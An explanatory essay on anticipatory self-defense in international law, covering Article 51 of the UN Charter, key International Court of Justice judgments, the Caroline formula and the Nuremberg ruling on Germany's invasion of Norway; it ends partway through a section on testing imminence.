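# Anticipatory self-defense in international law

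## The rule against force and its exceptions

Anticipatory self-defense is a state's use of force to stop an imminent armed attack. International lawyers disagree about whether the law permits it, and those who think it does disagree about how near the attack has to be. It is one possible justification for a first strike, which is any use of force, lawful or not, before the other side has attacked.

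A legal adviser whose government wants to strike first must determine whether the law ever allows this, whether the expected attack is imminent, and whether something short of force would stop it. If force is needed, the adviser must also consider how much the defense requires, whether allies can take part, and what the government owes if it has misread the other side. Answering these questions requires some knowledge of the rule against force, its exceptions, and how states make international law, which no parliament passes and courts seldom rule on.

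### The rule, two exceptions, and consent

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, the 1945 treaty that set up the UN, bans the "threat or use of force" by one member against another state. The ban covers force aimed at a state's territory or its political independence, and any other force that conflicts with the UN's purposes. Threatening an unlawful attack breaks this rule even if no attack follows. A government that sends its army against its own rebels may be breaking other laws, but it does not break this rule because it is not using force against another state.

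The first exception is in Article 51, which says that the Charter does not take away the "inherent right of individual or collective self-defence". The article sets a condition, "if an armed attack occurs", and a time limit, "until the Security Council has taken measures necessary to maintain international peace and security". In individual self-defense a state defends itself, and in collective self-defense it aids a victim that has asked for help. Either way, the state using force must report it to the Council immediately, in what diplomats call an Article 51 letter. Much of the argument about first strikes concerns the word "occurs", which seems to describe an attack already under way.

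"Armed attack" is also narrower than "force". In its 1986 judgment in Nicaragua's case against the United States, the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, limited the term to the gravest uses of force. The court counted a state's sending of armed bands across a border as an armed attack if the raid was on the scale of an attack by regular troops, but excluded a "mere frontier incident" and the supply of weapons to another country's rebels. Arming rebels may still be an unlawful use of force, but it does not give the government they are fighting a right of self-defense under Article 51, which requires an armed attack.

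The second exception is authorization by the Security Council, a UN body of fifteen states, five of which (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) are permanent members. Article 39 lets the Council identify any "threat to the peace", and Article 42 lets it take military action if measures such as sanctions would not be enough. A threat to the peace can exist long before anyone attacks, so the Council may lawfully authorize force when a state acting on its own judgment would have a much weaker legal case for using it.

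Consent works differently because there is no breach to excuse. Foreign troops whom a government invites to help fight an insurgency are not using force against that state. The court in the Nicaragua case treated coercion as the essence of unlawful intervention, and a genuine invitation removes it. Disputes about consent are usually about the facts of who had the authority to invite the troops and whether the troops went further than the state allowed.

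### Why the same rule exists twice

The ban on force binds states through the Charter and separately through customary international law, the rules that bind states because states generally follow them and accept them as law. The customary ban was decisive in the Nicaragua case, in which Nicaragua sued the United States for backing the contras, an armed movement fighting the Nicaraguan government. The United States had accepted the Court's jurisdiction with a reservation about multilateral treaties, which kept the judges from applying the Charter. American lawyers argued that this barred the whole claim, since the Charter had absorbed any custom on the subject. The judges disagreed and decided the case under custom.

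The judges began with Article 51, where the words "inherent right" make sense, in their view, only if a right of self-defense already existed outside the Charter. The Charter also has gaps that custom has to fill. It does not define "armed attack", and it does not state the rule that defensive force must be necessary and proportionate, which the judges called well established in custom and which both parties accepted.

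A treaty rule and the matching customary rule can have different effects. A state may be entitled to suspend a treaty toward a partner that has seriously breached it, but the customary rule still binds both of them. Similarly, the duty to send the Article 51 letter comes from the treaty, and under custom a state that sends nothing keeps its right of self-defense. The judges warned, though, that a missing letter may be evidence that the government did not itself believe it was acting in self-defense.

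Supporters of anticipatory self-defense also rely on this separation between custom and the Charter. They argue that the customary right was older and wider than the words "if an armed attack occurs". The Nicaragua judges expressly took no view on that point because neither side had raised it.

### How custom changes

*Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018), by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, sets out how to identify a customary rule. There must be a general practice among states, and states must accept that practice as law (*opinio juris*). The practice must be widespread, representative and consistent, although some breaches do not undermine the rule if states treat them as breaches. It needs no fixed duration, but the Commission ruled out "instant custom". The practice of states that the rule specially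 affects is indispensable evidence, though the Commission added that this does not mean the powerful states. Words, such as a diplomatic protest, can count as practice. Habit alone does not create law, so there is no customary rule that governments must roll out red carpets for visiting heads of state, because they do not believe the law requires it.

When a government bombs a neighbor, the effect on the law depends a good deal on the reason it gives. If it claims that it was responding to an armed attack, it is appealing to an exception that all states already accept. In the view of the International Court of Justice, this appeal confirms the rule, even if the facts do not support the claim. If the government claims a right that no state has claimed before, it is in effect proposing a change to the law, which can take hold only if other states come to share the claim.

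A government may also give purely political reasons for using force, but these do not change the law. American officials had at times defended intervention by pointing to another country's ideology or the level of its armaments. The judges treated these as statements of policy because the United States had not presented them as rules of law. This distinction matters when a president gives one explanation for a strike on television and the government's lawyers give a different one to the Security Council.

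Other states then accept the claim, protest or stay silent. Protest is the easiest to recognize. Mexico's ambassador, for example, told the Security Council that the American strikes on Venezuela of January 3, 2026, were a "clear violation of Article 2" of the Charter (excerpted in China Daily, *Mexico's statement at a UN Security Council meeting on Venezuela*, 2026). A protest like this makes it harder for anyone to cite the attack later as accepted practice.

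### Why silence is hard to read

In *Quantum of Silence*, a Harvard Law School study, Lewis, Modirzadeh and Blum (2019) examined the legal effect of governments' silence about the resort to force. They defined silence as the lack of any publicly discernible response, whether to an act that reflects a legal position or to an open statement of one. They found that most of what states do and claim about the resort to force draws no such response, and concluded that no amount of silence has clear legal effect. In a shorter Lawfare piece, *Silence and the Use of Force in International Law*, they noted that officials and courts may rely more heavily on scholars where the law is contested. If so, how scholars interpret silence may matter a good deal.

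Under the United Nations conclusions, silence counts as acceptance somewhat more readily, provided two conditions are met. The circumstances must have called for a reaction, typically because the conduct harmed the silent state's own interests. The state must also have known about the conduct and had enough time and ability to respond.

Just Security's *An Insider's View of the Life Cycle of Self-Defense Reports* described the UN Security Council's handling of Article 51 letters as opaque to most UN members, and reported that none of the letters it discussed had led to a public Council debate on their content. A later Just Security article found that the letters were still hard to obtain and that the UN still did not circulate them to all members. The subject had, however, drawn more attention after the United States and Iran both wrote to the Council in January 2020 about the killing of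 the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani.

Mexico tried to address this by convening an informal Council meeting on February 24, 2021 to discuss self-defense openly, as recorded in its *Chair's summary of the Arria-formula meeting of the Security Council* (2021). In a later position paper, Mexico argued that states had never had a real chance to react to the letters, so their silence could not amount to acquiescence in new readings of Article 51. Mexico is an interested party, but its argument fits the Commission's test, since a state can hardly accept a legal claim it has not seen.

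The argument is weaker for a large public bombing, which every foreign ministry hears about within hours. Even then, states may stay silent for reasons unrelated to the law, such as an ally's loyalty or a small trading partner's caution. An adviser can rely more safely on states that have explicitly called a strike lawful or unlawful.

### Anticipatory and preventive self-defense

In a hypothetical case, Country A learns that its neighbor, Country B, has ordered a missile attack for dawn. B's crews have fueled the missiles and moved them to their launch sites, and A destroys the missiles during the night. This is anticipatory self-defense because A expected a particular attack that was hours away.

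Suppose state B has long been hostile to state A and is building a factory that could produce missiles in three years. B has not ordered an attack and may never do so. If A bombs the factory anyway, it is engaging in preventive self-defense, which is the use of force against a threat that may grow into an attack but is not imminent.

Lawyers disagree about the dawn case. A's claim in the factory case has far less support, because A can point only to a capacity that B may acquire and to a guess about what B would do with it. Nearly every state could say the same about some neighbor.

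Governments use the word "pre-emptive" both for strikes against an imminent attack and for strikes against a more distant threat, sometimes because they have not thought about the difference and sometimes, probably, to obscure it. To tell which kind of strike a government has carried out, it is more useful to ask which attack it expected and how soon.

### Starting a war and fighting one

The rules above belong to the law on the resort to force, or *jus ad bellum*, which governs whether a state may use force. A separate body of law, known as the law of war or international humanitarian law, governs how people fight, including whom they may target and how they must treat prisoners. It binds both sides, even if one is using force lawfully. Soldiers can therefore commit war crimes in a lawful war, and an aggressor's army can in principle comply fully with the law of war.

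In the Nicaragua judgment, the court found the United States responsible for mines laid in or near Nicaraguan ports without any warning. Laying mines in another state's waters in peacetime is unlawful in itself. The judges found a further breach in the failure to warn. A Hague convention of 1907 requires even states at war to notify shipping of the danger, and the judges held that the humanitarian principles behind it applied. A timely warning would have avoided only the second breach.

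"Proportionality" has different meanings in the law on resort to force and the law of war, and the two are often confused. Under the law on resort to force, the whole operation must not go beyond what the defense requires. Under the law of war, the civilian harm expected from a particular attack must not be excessive compared with the military advantage.

### Who judges a claim

The acting state is the first to judge whether it may use force in self-defense, because nobody else could rule in time on an attack only hours away. Article 51 requires the state to report measures it has already taken. When one state defends another, the victim makes this first judgment. The International Court of Justice held that an ally may not act on its own assessment, and that the victim must declare that it has suffered an armed attack and ask for help.

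Other states then review the claim through the protests and endorsements already described. The Security Council may also review it, and all UN members have agreed to carry out the Council's decisions. But a non-procedural decision needs nine votes, and any permanent member can veto it, even when the decision concerns that member's own conduct. In 2022 Russia vetoed a resolution on its invasion of Ukraine, and the matter went to the General Assembly, where each member has one vote. On March 2, 141 of the 193 members voted to deplore Russia's aggression as a violation of Article 2(4), with 5 against and 35 abstaining (O'Connell 2025). The Assembly can only recommend, so the vote could not force a withdrawal, but it is strong evidence of how states understood the rule.

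Courts rarely rule on the use of force because the International Court of Justice can decide a case only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. It had jurisdiction over Nicaragua's case against the United States because of a declaration that the United States had deposited in 1946. The United States stayed away from the hearings on the merits, and the court rejected its claim of collective self-defense by twelve votes to three. When a losing state ignores a judgment, Article 94 of the Charter lets the winner take the matter to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto.

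## Whether Article 51 allows a first strike at all

The adviser has to ask how serious an attack would be before asking how close it is. If the expected harm would not amount to an armed attack, Article 51 would not allow force even after the harm had happened, so it can hardly allow force beforehand. If the harm would be serious enough, the next question is whether the right of self-defense begins before the attack does, and international lawyers disagree about that.

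### How grave the attack must be

The Nicaragua judgment limited the term "armed attack" to "the most grave forms of the use of force". The International Court of Justice judged gravity by an operation's "scale and effects", roughly how large it is and how much harm it does. The judges used that phrase about armed bands crossing a border, but governments and scholars now apply it to every kind of force.

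The court has never given a figure for deaths or damage. In a 2003 case about American attacks on Iranian oil platforms, it did not rule out that the mining of a single warship might be enough to trigger the right of self-defense, so the threshold may be lower than the words "most grave" suggest.

The test also applies to an attack that has not yet happened. Suppose state A learns that state B's border guards plan to fire a few shots across the frontier at midnight. A knows the time and place, but it expects only a frontier incident, so on the court's view Article 51 gives it no right to bomb B's barracks. The adviser therefore needs to learn from the intelligence services what the attack would do, as well as when it would come.

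A series of small attacks is harder to classify. Uganda sent troops deep into the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 1998 and defended this by citing rebel raids from Congolese territory, including one on a technical school in which 33 students died. In its 2005 *Armed Activities* judgment, the court found that even if the raids were "cumulative in character", no satisfactory evidence tied them to the Congolese government. It did not decide whether several small raids can add up to one armed attack.

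Some governments and judges reject the threshold or would draw it elsewhere. The United States has long maintained that any unlawful use of force can give rise to self-defense. Stephen Schwebel, the American judge who dissented from the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment, made a narrower objection. He thought Nicaragua had not only armed the rebels in El Salvador but also given their leaders a headquarters, a refuge, command facilities and training, and that all this together could amount to an armed attack. The majority's view is still the usual starting point. If a government relied on the American position, other states would probably object that any border clash could then become a legal ground for war.

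### Espionage, economic pressure and lost advantage

Spying is not an armed attack, however much it damages the victim. In 2020 American officials discovered that hackers had entered several government departments through software made by the company SolarWinds. The United States blamed Russian intelligence and in 2021 responded by imposing sanctions and expelling ten diplomats. Spying can still be unlawful. For instance, the International Court of Justice held in the Nicaragua case that an unauthorized flight over another country's territory infringes its sovereignty.

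Economic pressure is also well below the threshold for an armed attack. The United States ended its aid to Nicaragua in 1981, cut the quota for Nicaraguan sugar by 90 percent, and imposed a full trade embargo in 1985. The International Court of Justice did not regard these measures as a breach of even the customary rule against intervention, although it found that the embargo broke a treaty of friendship between the two countries. Closing another state's ports with warships is different, because the General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression lists blockade alongside invasion and bombardment.

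Acquiring a military capability is not a use of force, even if it permanently deprives another state of a strategic advantage. This applies to a state that is about to deploy a missile that makes a rival's defenses useless, or to overtake the rival in a technology on which its security depends. The Nicaragua judges found no general rule limiting how heavily a state may arm itself, apart from limits it has accepted. Chris Gevers, a law professor at the University of the Witwatersrand, made the same point about Iran in the Mail & Guardian's *Khamenei killing puts limits of self-defence under UN Charter to the test* (2026): "The requirement is not that a state has dangerous capabilities." A weapon matters under Article 51 when there is evidence that its owner is about to use it.

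### Cyber operations

Governments mostly apply the scale and effects test to cyber operations by comparing their results with those of bombs or missiles. The British attorney general said in 2018 that a state may act in self-defense against a cyber operation that causes, or imminently threatens, death and destruction on the scale of an armed attack. Standard examples are causing a nuclear reactor to melt down and disabling air traffic control so that aircraft crash. Using malware to open a dam above a town would also count as an armed attack on this approach, whereas copying the dam's blueprints would be espionage.

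States have not agreed on whether a cyber operation counts as an armed attack if it causes enormous losses without killing anyone or breaking anything, such as by erasing a country's bank records. In 2019, France's defense ministry included considerable economic damage among the effects that could make a cyber operation an armed attack. The Dutch government acknowledged that year that there was no international consensus on such cases.

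Even when a cyber operation causes physical damage, it may be unclear whether it is an armed attack. The Stuxnet malware, discovered in 2010, destroyed centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The *Tallinn Manual*, a 2013 study by international lawyers of how existing law applies to cyber warfare, reports that its experts agreed this was a use of force but disagreed over whether it was an armed attack. The legal case for a missile strike to prevent a similar operation would therefore be weak.

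The kind of operation is also difficult to identify in advance. An intruder in a power company's network may be there to steal files or to cut the power, and the early steps can look identical, so finding the intruder does not show that an armed attack is coming.

### The words of Article 51

If the expected harm is grave enough, the adviser must decide whether Article 51 allows a state to strike first. On the restrictive reading it does not, because the article preserves self-defense "if an armed attack occurs" and a future attack has not occurred. This is the more natural way to read a condition. For example, a lease that lets a tenant leave early "if the roof leaks" does not let him leave because the roof looks old.

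Supporters of the wider reading emphasize the words "inherent right". They argue that because nothing in the Charter shall "impair" that right, the older customary right to meet an imminent attack survived. They usually cite the diplomatic letters that followed the *Caroline* incident of 1837. They see an armed attack as the most obvious occasion for self-defense, but not the only one.

Article 2(4) bans force in general terms, and Article 51 makes an exception only for the situation it describes. If the older right of self-defense went further, its supporters have to explain how the rest of it survived the ban. Some argue that Article 2(4) never banned genuine defense, because defense is consistent with the purposes of the United Nations. This is possible, but it gives the words "if an armed attack occurs" very little effect.

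The scope of the "inherent right" in 1945 is also in some doubt. Many states had renounced war as an instrument of national policy in a 1928 treaty, and some lawyers think the customary right of self-defense had already narrowed by the time of the Charter. If they are correct, preserving that right would not preserve a broad right to act first.

The Charter's French text is as authoritative as the English. It preserves a "droit naturel", or natural right, of self-defense where a member "est l'objet d'une agression armée" (is the object of an armed aggression). Supporters of the wider reading argue that a state can be the object of an aggression before the first shot, much as a person can be the object of a plot, and that "aggression" suggests something broader than "attack". But the phrase is in the present tense, and the aggression must still be armed. In its bilingual judgments, the court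 uses *agression armée* as the French for "armed attack". The French wording makes the wider reading a little easier to defend but does not establish it.

"Natural right" does not add much either. Like "inherent right", it suggests that self-defense exists outside the Charter but does not specify how far that right extends. States can also agree to limit rights they regard as natural.

A narrower argument is that an attack can "occur," as Article 51 requires, before it does any damage. Missiles in flight are already part of an attack, and few supporters of the restrictive reading would make a state wait for them to land. The Israeli scholar Yoram Dinstein called a response at this stage "interceptive" self-defense. Japan's government has also taken the view that an attack can begin before it does damage. In 2003 its defense chief suggested that this could be so if North Korea announced that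 it would destroy Tokyo and started to fuel its missiles. That is close to the hypothetical dawn attack, in which B had fueled its missiles and given the order. A government that can show this much may be able to argue that it was responding to an attack, without relying on any right to anticipate one.

### What the drafters wanted

The major powers' proposals for the 1945 San Francisco conference contained no article on self-defense. According to the 1947 comment *Individual and Collective Self-Defense in Article 51 of the Charter*, the delegates added one to solve a "Latin-American crisis". The American republics had just agreed in the Act of Chapultepec to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. They feared that a veto in the new Security Council could stop them from helping one another, so they needed the Charter to recognize collective self-defense.

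This history gives the wider reading some support. If Article 51 was meant to protect a regional alliance, it would be odd for it also to abolish part of each state's individual right without anyone remarking on it. An early American draft, published in U.S. State Department records, also treated the two subjects separately. It recognized an "inherent right" of self-defense if the Council "fails to prevent aggression", and used the words "armed attack" in another sentence, about arrangements such as Chapultepec.

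But the delegates did not adopt that draft. The final article made an armed attack the condition for both individual and collective self-defense. When the American delegation's legal adviser pointed out that the new wording confined self-defense to cases of armed attack, delegate Harold Stassen replied that this was intentional. Another colleague asked about a hostile fleet that had set out for the Americas but had not yet attacked. Stassen thought the United States could send its own fleet to meet it, but could not fire first.

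Stassen's answer is probably the best single piece of historical evidence for the restrictive reading. But he gave it in private discussions within one delegation, and the other governments did not adopt his opinion by signing the Charter. Supporters of the wider reading can point to a public conference committee report, which recorded that the use of arms in "legitimate self-defense" remained "unimpaired". The report did not explain when self-defense was legitimate.

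Just Security's *The United Nations Charter at 75* argued that the drafters understood Article 51 to permit self-defense against armed aggression, and that states took decades to firmly establish that grave uses of force count as armed aggression. If so, lawyers on both sides may be relying on the drafters for an answer they had not worked out in today's terms. In any case, the ordinary rules of treaty interpretation treat drafting history as secondary to the text, its context and its purpose.

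### The argument from the Charter's purpose

One of the first purposes listed in the Charter is to take "effective collective measures" to prevent and remove threats to the peace. Supporters of the restrictive reading infer that the Security Council deals with threats, while a state acting alone may only respond to an attack. Other governments can also usually verify that an attack has happened, whereas predicting one depends on secret intelligence and a guess about the enemy's intentions. Naderi (2026), in *Weapons of Legal Justification*, argued that a right to strike first would weaken the Council and encourage other states to use force on their own judgment.

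The best reply is that a state may have no time to go to the Security Council, or may know that any action there would be vetoed. Karnavas, in *The Israeli Strike on Iran*, thought it "suicidal" to require Israel to absorb a nuclear blow before it could act. Stassen's advice to meet the enemy fleet and wait made sense when ships took days to cross an ocean, but it helps little against a missile that arrives in minutes and that the defender may be unable to shoot down.

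This reply is persuasive when an attack is about to begin. It is weaker for the case Karnavas was discussing, since he accepted that a nuclear capability months away was not imminent by classical standards. A wider right can also be used against the state that claims it. If state A may strike because state B's forces appear ready to attack, B may strike because A's forces appear ready to strike first, and each side's precautions become evidence that it plans to attack. The argument from purpose therefore provides reasonable support for a narrow exception, but it does not justify departing from the text whenever a threat is grave.

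### What the International Court of Justice has left open

The court has declined two clear opportunities to settle the matter. It took no view on imminent attacks in the *Nicaragua* case. It did the same in the *Armed Activities* case because Uganda insisted that it had not been acting against an anticipated attack.

The 2005 judgment nevertheless cast doubt on preventive force. A document from Uganda's high command listed five reasons for its operation, only one of which concerned something that had already happened. The judges called Uganda's stated security needs "essentially preventative". A few paragraphs later, they held that Article 51 justifies force only within its "strict confines" and does not allow a state to use force beyond them to protect "perceived security interests".

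The judges had just reserved their position on imminent attacks, so lawyers who read this passage as rejecting any right to act first go too far. The judges ruled out preventive self-defense, meaning force to prevent dangers that might arise from a political vacuum or an unfriendly neighbor. Still, their reference to strict confines suggests they were reluctant to widen them.

Writers on both sides have overstated what the court decided in the Nicaragua judgment. Naderi read it as limiting self-defense to attacks that have already occurred. The judges did write that a state must have "been the victim of an armed attack", but they wrote this immediately after setting aside the question of imminent attacks. Karnavas, who wants a more permissive rule, also described the court as having rejected "preemptive self-defence as a general principle".

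Schwebel foresaw this kind of misreading in his dissent, where he warned that some would infer from the Nicaragua judgment that self-defense always requires an armed attack. He noted that any such inference would be *obiter dictum*, a remark not needed to decide the case. He himself did not agree that Article 51 should be read as if it preserved self-defense "if, and only if" an armed attack occurs, or that it had eliminated the customary right.

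Schwebel's dissent is useful because it states the wider reading directly, but its authority is modest. He noted that neither side had argued the point, and he did not develop it. His objection also went beyond imminence, since it could allow self-defense against conduct that is not an armed attack. A government that quotes him may therefore have to defend a broader position than it needs.

### Where states stand

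The United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Israel are among the states that accept force against an imminent attack. The British attorney general told the House of Lords in 2004 that international law allows this, but not a strike against a more remote threat. In its 2019 paper on cyber operations, France likewise accepted force against an attack that is about to begin "in an imminent and certain manner" and rejected preventive self-defense. These governments disagree on what "imminent" means, and Israel and the United States have applied the term more loosely than some of the others.

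The largest group on the other side is the Non-Aligned Movement, which has about 120 members, mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America. In 2005, after a UN panel endorsed force against imminent attacks, the movement insisted that Article 51 is restrictive and that nobody should rewrite or reinterpret it. Its later summit declarations have repeated this. China also opposed reinterpreting the article that year and wanted the Security Council to decide whether an urgent threat existed.

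South Africa gave one of the plainest recent statements on this question. After the United States and Israel struck Iran on February 28, 2026, President Cyril Ramaphosa reiterated that international law does not permit anticipatory self-defense, the Mail & Guardian reported. He rejected the right itself, whereas a government that only calls a strike illegal may accept a right to act first but think that no attack was imminent.

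The number of states on each side is easy to exaggerate. The Non-Aligned Movement negotiates its declarations as a bloc, and a member that signs one may act differently when it feels threatened. India, a founding member, bombed what it described as a terrorist training camp in Pakistan in 2019, and its foreign secretary called this a "non-military preemptive action" against attacks being planned. On the other side, Naderi complained that a small circle of Western scholars and military manuals had cited one another until a contested view looked like settled law. He is right that scholars' books are not state practice, but a manual that a government has adopted can be evidence of that government's legal position, though not of any other state's.

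It is difficult to argue that a new customary right has developed since 1945, because so many governments formally oppose one. Supporters of the wider reading therefore have to rely mainly on the claim that an older right survived the Charter. The restrictive reading has a similar weakness, because its supporters cannot show that all the parties to the Charter have come to agree with it.

### Advising while the rule is in dispute

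An adviser can give firm advice in the easier cases. Article 51 does not allow force to prevent espionage, an embargo or the loss of a military lead. If a rival is merely acquiring a weapon and no attack is in prospect, both readings forbid force. If missiles are already in the air, the target state may defend itself.

If a grave attack is imminent but has not begun, a government's legal adviser should tell ministers that the legal argument for striking first is serious but that many governments reject it. Simply calling the strike "lawful" would hide a risk that ministers ought to weigh. The state using force would also bear the burden of proof in any later case. In the Oil Platforms case, the International Court of Justice required the United States to prove that it had been the victim of an armed attack.

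The safest course is to rely on the narrowest ground the evidence supports. If B's crews have received an order to fire and started the launch sequence, A's lawyers should argue that the attack has begun, and rely on the right to anticipate an attack only as an alternative argument. They should avoid general language about threats and security interests, which would invite comparison with the language of Uganda's high command.

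The adviser must also check what the government has said before. A lawyer in London can rely on two decades of public statements that force against an imminent attack is lawful, while one in Pretoria would have to explain why the president's position had changed. An ally that reads Article 51 restrictively may refuse to let the bombers use its airfields.

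## Testing for imminence with the Caroline standard

Lawyers who accept a right to act before an attack begins still have to decide how close the attack must be. Most start from what has become the standard test of imminence, a sentence that Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, wrote to a British diplomat in 1841. He was arguing about the *Caroline*, a steamboat that British forces had burned three years earlier.

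### The raid and the arrest of Alexander McLeod

In December 1837, after a failed rebellion against British rule in what is now Ontario, rebels and American volunteers occupied Navy Island in the Niagara River. The *Caroline*, a privately owned American steamer, brought them weapons and recruits from the New York shore. The rebels were already shelling the Canadian shore and boats on the river. Navy Island was British territory, as James Green noted in his review of *Destroying the Caroline*, a 2018 history of the affair by the Canadian law professor Craig Forcese. Some later writers mistakenly placed the island in the United States.

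On the night of December 29, a party of Canadian militia under British authority crossed the river to capture the steamer. Lord Palmerston, the British foreign secretary, later described the raid in a letter that the US Senate printed in 1843. The raiders expected to find the steamer at Navy Island, but it was at Schlosser, on the American side. After a short fight, they drove everyone ashore. The current was too strong for them to tow the steamer to Canada, so they set it on fire and let it drift toward Niagara Falls. At least one American, Amos Durfee, died. Popular accounts added more victims, including a cabin boy called Little Billy, but Forcese could not establish that anyone else was killed.

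In 1840 New York arrested Alexander McLeod, a British subject from Canada, and charged him with murder and arson over the raid. In March 1841 Henry Fox, the British minister in Washington, demanded his release. Fox wrote that the colonial authorities had planned the raid as a public act of defense, so no foreign court could hold an individual responsible for it. He added that his government was convinced McLeod had not taken part.

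Webster accepted the point about individual responsibility, but replied that the federal government could not simply take a prisoner away from a New York court. The New York judges rejected McLeod's claim to immunity and tried him, and a jury acquitted him. Waxman (2018) argues in *The 'Caroline' Affair in the Evolving International Law of Self-Defense* that war with Britain might have been unstoppable if the state had convicted and executed him. Congress later gave federal courts power to hear similar claims.

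Britain had claimed the raid as its own act to protect McLeod, so it also had to justify the raid. Webster addressed that justification in his reply to Fox on April 24, 1841.

### What Webster asked Britain to prove

Webster wrote that Britain had to show a "necessity of self-defence" that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". It also had to show that the colonial authorities, even if they had needed to enter American territory, had done "nothing unreasonable or excessive". He explained that an act justified by necessity "must be limited by that necessity, and kept clearly within it".

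The passage puts the burden of proof on the state that used force. "Necessity of self-defence" means the force must be used for protection, not to punish past raids or gain a better position for future ones. "Instant" means the need exists now, and "overwhelming" means the danger is too serious to tolerate. Today the requirement of an armed attack largely serves the same purpose as "overwhelming".

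"No choice of means" means that the state had no alternative to force, such as a warning, an arrest, or a request that the other government deal with the problem. Webster asked whether the British could have warned the people on board the Caroline, and whether it would have been enough to seize and hold the vessel.

The phrase "no moment for deliberation" is the hardest to apply. If it means that nobody may stop to think, it rules out every strike that a cabinet has discussed. It would also have ruled out the *Caroline* raid, however urgent the danger, because the British commanders had chosen a plan and collected volunteers and boats. A more workable reading is that there must be no time left to resolve the matter peacefully. But Webster may have intended something stricter, since he also wanted Britain to show that its men could not have waited for daylight.

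Lawyers quote the second half of the passage less often, but much of Webster's complaint was about how the British had carried out the raid. He accused them of attacking in the dark while "unarmed men were asleep on board", and of not trying to separate the innocent from the guilty. Palmerston answered these points in his letter of August 1841. He maintained that a night attack was likely to kill fewer people on both sides, because a crew that saw the boats coming could have prepared to resist. According to British witnesses, the boarders had carried no firearms and had checked that the steamer was empty before burning her. The American minister in London, Andrew Stevenson, replied that this account differed from the American one on essential facts, and asked for the evidence.

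A state can therefore satisfy the first half of the formula and fail the second. If a militia in state B is about to fire one rocket launcher at state A, A may have no alternative to destroying the launcher, but that does not entitle it to destroy B's air force. The two halves correspond to the modern conditions of necessity and proportionality.

In the United States, a critic quoted in The North Carolinian in July 1841 complained that Webster's letter described the wrong powerfully but then asked for no atonement. In Britain, the jurist Robert Phillimore defended the raid in 1842 by pointing out that rebels on Navy Island had fired on the frontier day and night. Forcese noted in *The Merits of the Case*, a chapter of his book, that opinion often divided along national lines.

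Britain then sent Lord Ashburton to Washington to settle several disputes. Webster repeated the passage in a letter to him on July 27, 1842. Ashburton replied the next day that he accepted the principle but thought the raid met it, and he regretted that Britain had not explained itself and apologized sooner. On August 6 Webster welcomed the agreement on principle and let the matter drop, although the two governments still disagreed about whether the raid met the test. In September the British magazine The Spectator reported that the correspondence had brought the question to a compromise.

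### How much authority the formula has

The Caroline formula is an odd source for a rule about attacks that have not begun, because the attack on Canada had begun weeks before the raid. Forcese thought the raid was easiest to see as an effort to weaken that attack and stop it from growing, and he called the later use of the incident in debates on anticipatory self-defense "astonishing". Waxman agreed and admitted making the same mistake. Green thought one could still call the raid partly anticipatory, since the steamer had docked for the night and the next attack had not started, but he found this view less credible after reading Forcese.

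War was also lawful in 1837, so a government needed to argue self-defense mainly when it had used force on the territory of a state it wanted to stay at peace with. Britain was in that position. No general ban on force existed, so Webster's test was not an exception to one. This does not necessarily favor a looser test today. If a government had to show an overwhelming necessity when war was lawful, it is hard to see why it should have to show less now that the Charter prohibits force.

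Webster was also an advocate, and a demanding standard suited his argument that Britain had violated American territory. The United States had not always held itself to such a standard. In 1817 and 1818 it sent troops into Spanish Florida, arguing that Spain was failing to stop attacks from there. Britain made a similar case for burning the *Caroline*.

Two governments cannot create general customary law by exchanging letters. Maria Occelli's *Sinking the Caroline* (2003) argues that the restrictions in the formula should not be regarded as customary law. Green's *Docking the Caroline* (2006) concludes that the formula is not itself today's customary law, but is too useful for understanding that law to be left out of the discussion. Christine Gray wrote in her standard textbook on the use of force that the incident had attained a "mythical authority", but she dropped the phrase from the 2018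 edition.

The best argument for the formula is that governments and judges have kept using it. Britain accepted the wording even though it had strong reasons to resist it. In 1981 Sierra Leone's delegate used the formula in the Security Council to criticize Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor, and a British attorney general discussed it in a 2017 speech on self-defense. These governments were not relying on the facts of the Caroline raid, so historians' corrections do little to weaken their position. But a few citations do not show that most states accept the formula. A government that reads Article 51 restrictively could also agree that the formula fairly states the old law but deny that the old law survived the Charter.

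### Germany's defense over Norway

The most important court decision to use the formula came from the International Military Tribunal at Nuremberg, which tried leading Nazis after the Second World War. Germany had invaded neutral Norway on April 9, 1940, and the defendants argued that it had to act before Britain and France occupied the country. According to *Remembering the Caroline*, another chapter on the affair's legacy, their argument led to the first thorough treatment of self-defense after the war.

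The judges quoted Webster's words as the standard for "preventive action in foreign territory". They then examined what German leaders had written before the invasion. In October 1939 Admiral Raeder submitted a memorandum titled "Gaining of Bases in Norway", which discussed Germany's strategic position and did not mention forestalling the Allies. On March 13, 1940 General Jodl wrote in his diary that Hitler was still looking for an excuse. Ten days later the naval staff recorded that it did not expect a large British move into Norwegian waters at that time.

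The defense had some factual support. Captured Allied documents showed a definite plan to occupy Norwegian harbors and airfields. The Allies had intended to start laying mines in Norwegian waters on April 5 but postponed this to April 8, the day before Germany invaded. The judges nevertheless found that the Allied plans had not caused the invasion. Germany had wanted bases from which to attack Britain and France, and had at most hoped to prevent an Allied occupation at some future date.

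Under this decision, it matters what the attacker believed when it attacked, so a government cannot justify an attack by discovering afterward that the danger was closer than it had thought. The judges also rejected the claim that Germany alone could decide whether it had needed to act. They reasoned that international law could be enforced only if someone else could eventually investigate a claim of self-defense.

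The decision is a limited precedent for anticipatory self-defense. The German documents were so damaging that the judges did not have to say how close an attack must be. They also applied the law of 1940, before Article 51 existed. Their judgment is good evidence that the Caroline formula still applied after war became unlawful, but not that it still applied after the UN Charter took effect.

### Four questions about an expected attack

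No intelligence agency can report that a danger is "overwhelming". A legal adviser can, however, turn the formula into questions that soldiers, spies and diplomats are able to answer:

- Can the other side carry out a grave attack with the forces it has now?
- Has it decided to attack?
- How much time is left before the attack begins?
- What could stop the attack in that time, apart from striking first?

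Capability is usually the easiest to establish, because satellites can photograph tanks and aircraft. It also proves the least, since most armies can attack a neighbor at any time. It is mainly useful for ruling cases out. If B's missiles cannot yet fly, no missile attack is imminent, even if B's president has threatened one.

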